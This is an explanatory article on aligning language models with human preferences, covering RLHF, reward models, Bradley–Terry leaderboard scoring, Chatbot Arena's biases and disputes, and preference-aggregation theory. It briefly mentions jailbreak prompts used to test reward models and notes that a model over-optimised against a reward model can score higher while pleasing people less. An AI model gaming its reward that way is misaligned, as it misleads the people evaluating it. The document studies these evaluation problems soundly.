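# Aligning language models with human preferences, and the problem of evaluating it without people

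## What aligning a language model with human preferences means

A language model is a computer program, like the ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text (the answer). Aligning a model with human preferences means adjusting it so that it gives the answers people would want. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes this as the standard last step in building a language model. Whether the adjustment has worked depends on the people who read the answers, so developers usually test it by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. This is slow and expensive, and people judge some subjects badly, so a good deal of research goes into evaluating models with few people or none.

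Models need this adjustment because developers first train them to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way, and in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) it attributed the model's untruthful and toxic outputs partly to the gap between predicting words and doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. This is a reasonable prediction, since a web page that opens with a writing exercise may well go on to another, but it doesn't give the user a story. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI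 to follow instructions* (2022) that, for the same reason, GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity and the Big Bang when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old.

### The goal as a formula

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe the goal as an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. In an appendix, they define alignment more generally as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes alike. They add that this leaves many questions open, including whose rankings count, how to combine different people's rankings, and whether the rankings should reflect what people want now, what they would want on reflection, or what is good for them.

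A formula has to settle some of this. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, the value that user places on it, and ask for a model with a high average. They work with one prompt at a time. Averaging over prompts as well gives

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u_i(x,y)\big]$$

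Here π is a candidate model, x is a prompt, i is a person, and y is the model's answer to x. Person i places value u_i(x, y) on that answer, and each 𝔼 is an average. The goal is to choose the model whose answers people value most, averaged over prompts and people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also treats the average across types of user as the natural target when one model must serve everybody and the developer cannot tell which type each user is.

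Averaging is a choice that people can object to, because it can favor an answer that insults some users. Suppose nine users in ten value an answer at 0.8 and the tenth, whom it insults, values it at 0. The average is 0.72, which beats a blander answer that all ten value at 0.7. Ouyang and colleagues think the average is sometimes the wrong target for this sort of reason, and they suggest giving a minority group's preferences more weight when a text mainly affects that group. The formula can include such weights, but someone has to choose them.

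*Beyond RLHF* makes a more basic objection, that the definition of alignment involves no reward to be maximised. Pure maximisation can also remove variety. If one poem scores slightly higher than every other, the best model by the formula returns that poem every time someone asks for one. The objection seems partly fair, since users may value variety and a score for one answer at a time cannot measure it. The formula still describes what most developers want when a single reader receives a single answer.

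A developer can inspect the model, list the prompts and store every answer, but won't find u_i in any of them, because it is a fact about the reader. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, ran an experiment that shows this. Each of 1,454 American participants read one patient's question from an online medical forum and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply. Physicians wrote some replies and a chatbot wrote others, and the researchers separately varied what they told participants about the source. The same chatbot replies averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy among readers who thought a physician had written them, and 3.30 among readers who thought a chatbot had. Text can still be good evidence of its own value, since tastes are regular enough to predict, but any such prediction depends on something learned from people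 or assumed about them.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

Some tasks are checkable, meaning that a fixed procedure can verify the answer. If a user asks a model for 17 × 24, a one-line program can compare the answer with 408. The program uses no information about the user. This check assumes that the user wants the correct product, but that is true of practically everyone who asks for one, so people don't notice the assumption. Other checkable tasks include writing programs that must pass a set of tests and answering the multiple-choice exams that developers have long used to rank models.

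Writing a letter of condolence is an open-ended task, because many different letters would be acceptable and there is no answer key to mark them against. A program could check that the letter spells the dead man's name correctly and stays under a page. But each check adds an assumption about what the mourner cares about, and together the checks fall well short of capturing what makes one letter better than another. Comparing the letter with an example letter does not help much either. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found the older measures of overlap with a reference text ineffective for open-ended questions.

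Preferences about consolation are hard to measure even when people judge the replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, then rated the reply they got from that source. In the first three studies, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The rating gap was nearly 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where research assistants wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 in the third, which used human replies picked for quality. Ranking the two sources by participants' choices would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by ratings.

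Learning who wrote a message can also make people think less of it after they have read it. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) had people judge messages about a birth or a terminal illness before and after learning who had supposedly written them. Perceived authenticity and respect fell most when ChatGPT was named. In a similar case in February 2023, administrators at Vanderbilt University emailed the campus about a mass shooting at another university, with small print crediting ChatGPT for the wording. The school later apologised, HuffPost reported. An automatic grader that saw only the body of the email would have had no reason to mark it down.

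Open-ended tasks make up much of what people use language models for. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort prompts from OpenAI's customers, about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were classification and question answering. Tests built from questions with checkable answers can miss differences that users notice. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that standard benchmarks could not effectively distinguish aligned chatbots from the base models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the aligned ones.

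### Learning from comparisons

People cannot easily state u_i as a number, but they can say which of two things they like better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where the usual approach is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. For many goals, nobody knows how to write the reward down, and a person could not feasibly supply it by hand because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred, because people made comparisons more consistently than they gave absolute scores. They then fitted a function that predicted these choices and used its output as the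 reward. A simulated robot named Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. They first had contractors write good answers to a set of prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, then took three further steps.

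1. Collect comparisons. A rater, meaning a person who compares or scores answers, saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. Each verdict of the form "this answer is better than that one" is a human label, and a collection of them is preference data. The data covered about 33,000 prompts.

2. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). The team adjusted it until the answers that raters preferred tended to get the higher numbers, using a formula that ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater picks one over the other.

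3. Train against the reward model. The language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, for which no rater supplied any labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

In symbols, and leaving out refinements, the third step looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

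The second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because a model trained too hard on r can score higher while people like its answers less. This expression replaces the goal's u_i with r and drops the average over people. A single scoring function now represents everyone, and Gölz and colleagues call the person it describes a "mythical" user. *VRM* (2026) still begins from the same sequence of preference pairs, reward model and penalised training.

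The team again used human raters to test InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Against a GPT-3 model of the same size, InstructGPT's win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred its answer, was 85%. Adding worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt lowered that figure to 71%, so part of the gap came from GPT-3 failing to treat its input as an instruction. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned more than the individual tastes of the people who trained it.

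The raters often disagreed, however. Their agreement rate, or how often two raters gave the same verdict on the same item, was about 73%, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. The reward model predicted the choices of raters it had learned from 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time, so it did roughly as well as one rater would at predicting another. If each rater independently picked the more popular answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability would have to be about 84% to produce 73% agreement. A predictor that always named the more popular answer would then be right about 84% of the time.

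The labels came from about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They guessed at the intentions of customers they never met, and they followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. The instructions prioritized helpfulness for the training labels, and truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to this group's stated preferences, not to "human values" more broadly.

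### Three ways for people to be absent

InstructGPT relied on people in both training and the final test. Developers can leave people out of either stage, and people can also be absent, in a sense, while sitting at the screen.

A language model can be aligned with human preferences without people supplying any of the training labels. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) says that preference pairs come either from human annotators or from strong language models prompted to choose between responses, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) lists reinforcement learning from AI feedback alongside RLHF as a normal way to align a model. A developer who trains a model with AI labels can still ask people afterwards whether they like the result.

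Some evaluations use no labels from people. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers in place of human raters, and reported that it agreed with human verdicts over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Mistakes are harder to catch in this setup because the developer has automated the test that would have revealed them. One remedy is to have people check a sample. For *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), researchers had language models make 50,000 forced choices between conversations in which someone consoles a person over, for instance, a lost job or the death of a parent. They then showed 150 of the conversations to human raters to test whether people preferred the ones the models had scored as more empathic.

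People may also give verdicts without being able to tell which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues cite summaries of whole books as difficult for people to evaluate directly. A rater who has not read the book is unlikely to notice a missing chapter. Christiano and colleagues had already met this problem in the Atari game Qbert. Their system learned slowly but ended up close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning when a program with access to the true score compared clips of play. With human contractors making the comparisons, it never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. If so, hiring more contractors to watch the same clips would not have solved the problem.

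## How people's comparisons become a score

To rank models or train one, somebody has to turn people's votes into numbers. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT's reward model with a formula from 1952. Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, uses the same formula. The website began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena until January 2026.

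### From a vote to a leaderboard

When a visitor to Arena asks for help with, say, a letter of condolence, the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because they could hardly get so many strangers to apply one grading standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, who chose their own prompts.

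Win rates alone would make a poor ranking, since a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, allows for the strength of the opposition. It gives each language model a single score, r, and ties the gap between two scores to the chance of a win:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win, and A's chance of winning approaches 1 as its lead grows. A model that faces strong opponents can have a high score even if it loses many of its battles.

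The scores come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 votes. If A's true chance of winning is p, the probability of that particular run of votes is p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰, which is largest when p is 0.7. Putting 0.7 into the formula gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or ln(7/3), which is about 0.85. Leaderboards usually stretch this to the Elo scale familiar from chess by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so A leads B by about 147 points. With dozens of models, a computer adjusts all the scores together to maximise

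$$\sum_{t}\log P(\text{winner of vote }t\text{ beats loser of vote }t)$$

Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues also divide each vote's contribution by the probability of drawing that pair.

The formula can predict contests that never happened. If B also beats C 70% of the time, the two gaps add up to about 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. Real votes can contradict this prediction. Suppose each pair meets 100 times, but A beats C only 60 times. No three scores can reproduce all three results, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The best compromise has A beating B and B beating C about 60% of the time each, and A beating C about 70% of the time, so every prediction is off by about ten percentage points. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that single scores also can't represent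 voters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Chance adds a separate error. After 100 votes, A's 70% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so A's lead could be anywhere from about 78 to 230 Elo points. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Measuring a nearly even contest to within one percentage point, or about seven Elo points, takes about 9,600 votes (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01²).

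Arena publishes an interval around each score and, since November 2025, has also shown a "rank spread", the best and worst place a model could hold given all the models' intervals. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) quotes researchers who found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons, and who warned that a newcomer could look stronger than it is. The ranking code that LMArena later released still uses Bradley–Terry, with a reweighting step for models with fewer comparisons.

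### What comparisons can and cannot fix

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gaps between scores are identifiable as long as chains of battles, with wins in both directions, connect all the models. The overall level of the scores is not identifiable, because adding 10 to every score changes none of the gaps and so none of the predicted votes. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero and measure the others relative to it.

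A reward model scores individual answers, but the votes determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. If r(x, y) fits the votes, so does r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. Suppose raters prefer one condolence letter to another 70% of the time, and one answer about a drug dose to another 70% of the time. Scores of 2 and 1.15 would fit either pair, and so would −3 and −3.85. Raters could vote this way even if both letters were kind and both drug answers were dangerous.

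This does not harm the training step described earlier, because the model chooses among answers to the same prompt, and adding the same constant to all their scores cannot change which is best. But the constant matters to a developer deciding whether the best available answer is good enough to send or whether the model should refer the question to a doctor.

Arena's "both are bad" button lets people say that neither answer is acceptable, and their use of it has risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked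 a winner showed no trend in 2024. People's standard for an acceptable answer went up, but their order of preference between the models stayed the same.

Harder prompts could have produced the same pattern. The public log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on labels for things like language and complexity. Still, the rise appeared on easy English prompts and among individual voters tracked over time by network address. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Rising expectations seem the most likely explanation.

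The models on the site improved a great deal over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, but voters called both answers bad about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by measuring each model against other, unchanged reference models that people judged in the same month. This makes verdicts from different months comparable, but a developer still has to decide how good the reference models are.

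Even the gaps between scores depend partly on which curve the formula assumes. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a formula using the bell curve instead of the logistic curve would predict that A beats C 85% of the time, compared with the 84% given above. The difference is small here, and the order of the models stays the same.

### Whose prompts, and whose votes

A score also depends on who voted and what they asked. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on programming questions and 40% of votes on requests for letters. If 70% of the prompts are about programming, A wins 54% of the votes overall and ranks above B, but if 70% are requests for letters, A wins 46% and ranks below B. Which order is right depends on what the leaderboard's reader wants a model for, so collecting more votes of the same kind will not settle it.

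Arena's mix of users and prompts has favoured some groups and topics over others, and it has changed over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that its users lean towards software developers. One released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

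Such shifts can distort a ranking if some models are withdrawn during them. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and shifted the prompts from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the ranking, because its old results still counted towards all the models' scores while no new ones came in. On the real site, they found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement, although the site officially listed 47 as retired.

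The French government runs a second public source of votes, a site called compar:IA, with a rather different population. It also shows users two anonymous answers and asks them to choose. *compar:IA* (2026) reports more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes from a general audience by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. The government releases the conversations and votes under open licences, partly because such data is scarce in languages other than English.

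Researchers who use these votes must choose which ones to count. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of formatting, length and vocabulary, excludes ties and uses 137,293 French battles with a clear winner. The site chose the two models at random in 72% of these battles, and users chose both in 19%. People who choose a pairing may have particular tasks in mind, so a ranking could change depending on whether it includes their votes.

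### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters can like an answer for its layout as well as its content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding a term to the formula:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here z is how much longer A's answer is than the other, divided by the combined length of the two. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives a z of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. γ, which is fitted along with the scores, measures how much voters reward length. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The corrected r estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

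Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

Neither ranking is simply the true one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is more likely to be right, so the correction can take away credit it deserves. They proposed randomised trials to measure how much of the effect comes from length itself. Readers who find headings useful also have a real preference for them, which a developer may have good reason to satisfy. The corrected score suits someone who cares mainly about content and would rather decide on layout separately.

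### Private testing

A developer can also influence its ranking by choosing which models to enter. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, examined data on about two million battles. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to overstate its model's quality, because the highest score is likely to be due partly to luck.

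To see how large the effect could be, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulations are less informative, because in one place the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another it gives about 50 from testing 20.

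LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers picked. LMArena's own analysis put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and LMArena expected even that to vanish as new votes came in. The response also notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise.

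That last point is correct, but it supports Singh and colleagues' argument. If noise alone can separate identical models by 17 points, with four rivals between them, a company gains from being allowed to publish the higher score. The copies' margins of error, about 20 points, imply a standard error of about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. That is well short of 100 points, but enough to pass several models where scores are close together. More votes per variant would reduce this overestimate, which helps to explain Arena's lower figure.

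The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had published a policy in March 2024 that described anonymous tests of unreleased models and allowed developers to withdraw a model. LMArena said that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

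Private tests give developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on a set of 500 Arena prompts, and the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The latter scored slightly lower on a general multiple-choice exam, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. LMArena objected that a language model, not people, had judged the comparisons. The experiment shows that Arena data can improve a model's answers to Arena-style prompts, as judged by that language model, but the gain in human votes could be larger or smaller.

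### Llama 4 and votes from real people

New votes can correct a score that is high by luck, but not one that is high because the developer tuned the model to please Arena's voters. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't the one Meta released, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

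LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preference. The released version ranked below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the site, and a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. AINews reported that Meta told TechCrunch it often experimented with variants and that this one was "chat optimized".

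People who saw the two unlabelled answers really did prefer the experimental model's, but readers of the leaderboard took the score as evidence about a different model. The preference also might not last, because a voter who enjoys a cheerful answer with emoticons once may tire of the style after a week of using it at work. Arena's votes provide little evidence about this because they follow short conversations, which averaged 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues published. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 2026, restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

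### Arena in 2026

Arena kept its leading position in the field after the dispute. In June 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its leaderboards now cover images, video, search and programming as well as text. Arena added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

Arena has also become a sizeable business. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other companies detailed evaluations drawn from its community of users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that annualised revenue had reached 100 million dollars by June 2026, although the chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by use and the income does not automatically recur. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company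 at 3.1 billion dollars in October 2026, up from 1.7 billion in January. Arena said then that it had moved beyond preference votes to measure factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks. It also launched an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This gives it a reason to keep large customers happy, but also to protect a reputation for fairness, since a leaderboard that nobody trusted would be worth little to those customers. Outsiders can check some of the work because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes.

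## What people's choices leave undecided

A vote on Arena, or a human label in a training set, records which of two answers somebody picked, but not why they picked it or how much they cared. Both gaps limit what a developer can learn from any number of choices, and the missing reason matters even when only one person is choosing.

### One person's choices

Suppose a rater picks the longer of two condolence letters. She may find it kinder, or she may have skimmed both and taken length as a sign of care. She may also have had no opinion about such letters until she had to choose.

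The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences on the spot like this, so their answers depend partly on the question. In their best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. In the experiments by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, participants similarly chose to hear from a human but rated the AI's replies higher.

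In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite further cases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. In another, the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knew exactly how a person would act in every situation could not tell such errors apart from the person's preferences without further assumptions.

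Their model splits a person in two. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those numbers into behaviour, complete with the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour b if p(R) = b. Any R at all can be part of an explanation, because there is always a planner that produces b whatever the goals are. For a rater who always picks the longer letter, all of these fit:

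- She has no goals and simply picks the longer letter.
- Her only goal is to pick the longer letter, and she achieves it every time.
- Her only goal is to avoid the longer letter, and she fails every time.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The three explanations above are about as short as possible, because each consists of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. A more sensible explanation, in which she wants comforting letters but length sometimes misleads her, also has to specify when and by how much. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the goals and the planner are reversed, so that she hates comforting letters and is bad at avoiding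 them.

The results about the odd explanations have been proved for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a plausible conjecture.

The theorems show that goals can't be inferred without assumptions about human error, but in practice people always make such assumptions. They constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, would resolve the remaining uncertainty about people's goals.

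A weak assumption about how often raters make mistakes can rule out some explanations of their votes. Suppose 66% of raters pick letter A over letter B. If raters pick the letter they don't prefer 10% of the time, then 70% of them prefer A, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If they make that mistake 90% of the time, only 30% prefer A, and the votes come out the same. Assuming that raters usually pick the letter they prefer rules out the second possibility. The Bradley–Terry formula includes a stronger version of this assumption, that people are more likely to pick an answer the more they value it.

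The calculation works because the mistakes affect both letters equally. Suppose instead that 45% of raters would prefer A, the longer letter, on a careful reading, and that a fifth of the rest pick A because of its length. A then gets 56% of the votes, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't correct the result. The developer needs evidence about the mistake, which could come from giving some raters more time.

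*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends treating errors as the result of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This would rule out the possibility that a rater always fails to choose what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and expected them to be extremely hard to apply. For short answers on familiar subjects, though, it seems safe to assume raters mostly pick what they want.

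### How much people care

The answer that most people choose can have the lower average value, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of value, and 40% prefer B by 3 units. A wins the vote, but switching everyone from A to B would lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units per user and gain 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so B is better on average. Now suppose the majority prefer A by 3 units and the minority prefer B by 1. The votes are the same, but A is better on average by 1.4 units.

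Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method that sees only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited data. In their example, a company trains an assistant for American students applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which go to low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons makes the assistant mention the grants less often. That saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

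The theorem assumes that people always pick the answer they value more. If they choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, their choices also reflect how strong their preferences are, because people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. In the first example, with values on the formula's scale, people who prefer A by 1 unit would pick it 73% of the time, and people who prefer B by 3 would pick it 95% of the time. B would then win about 54% of the votes, and it also has the higher average value. But this works poorly for strong preferences, because the probability of picking an answer levels off near 100%. If the majority preferred A by 3 units and the minority preferred B by 30, A would win 57% of the votes even though B's average value would be far higher.

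A developer can also ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that training on such data produced models with higher preference ratings and higher scores on preference benchmarks. It suggests studying other ways to ask, such as how much of a fixed budget people would spend to get one answer rather than the other. This could introduce its own errors, since the social security numbers shifted the prices people stated. People would also have a reason to exaggerate if stronger preferences counted for more, but a fixed budget limits this because spending more on one answer leaves less for the rest.

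### How the standard formula settles disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model. This usually includes the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

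The rule can hide strong disagreement. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three condolence letters as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 67 to 33. Each letter therefore has an average win rate of 50%, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. A developer who looked only at the scores would think that users were indifferent between the letters, even though every user has a clear order of preference.

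Huang and colleagues handle such cycles by adding a second component to the reward model that depends on which two answers it is comparing. With Gemma-2B, a small model, this improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. The gain may be small because cycles are uncommon in that test, or because the added component captures them poorly.

Bradley–Terry training can also reject an answer that most people prefer to every alternative. Suppose 60% of users rank the letters A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other letters. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score and the model learns to write B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, the model would learn to write A.

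This gives A's supporters a reason to lie. If they all voted for C over B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known to reward this tactic.

They also show that the rule correctly ranks answers by average value if users' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. That might be roughly true of two competent explanations of photosynthesis, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant case, where a few users value one piece of information far more than everyone else does.

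To test the theory on real data, the researchers used comparisons in which Anthropic had asked raters to choose either the more helpful answer or the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both.

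They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, with a wider range where raters seem to have judged by different standards. In the better of two versions, ranking answers by the bottom of the range reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method doesn't require a record of which instruction each rater followed, but it penalises any answer that people disagree about. It might therefore count against a religious letter of condolence as well as a recipe for explosives.

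### How much value training can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much value a training method can lose. They define the method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the value that was achievable.

They assume that every user follows a personal version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number k multiplies the gap between two answers' values on their scale from 0 to 1. The higher k is, the more sharply choices respond to value. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

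$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

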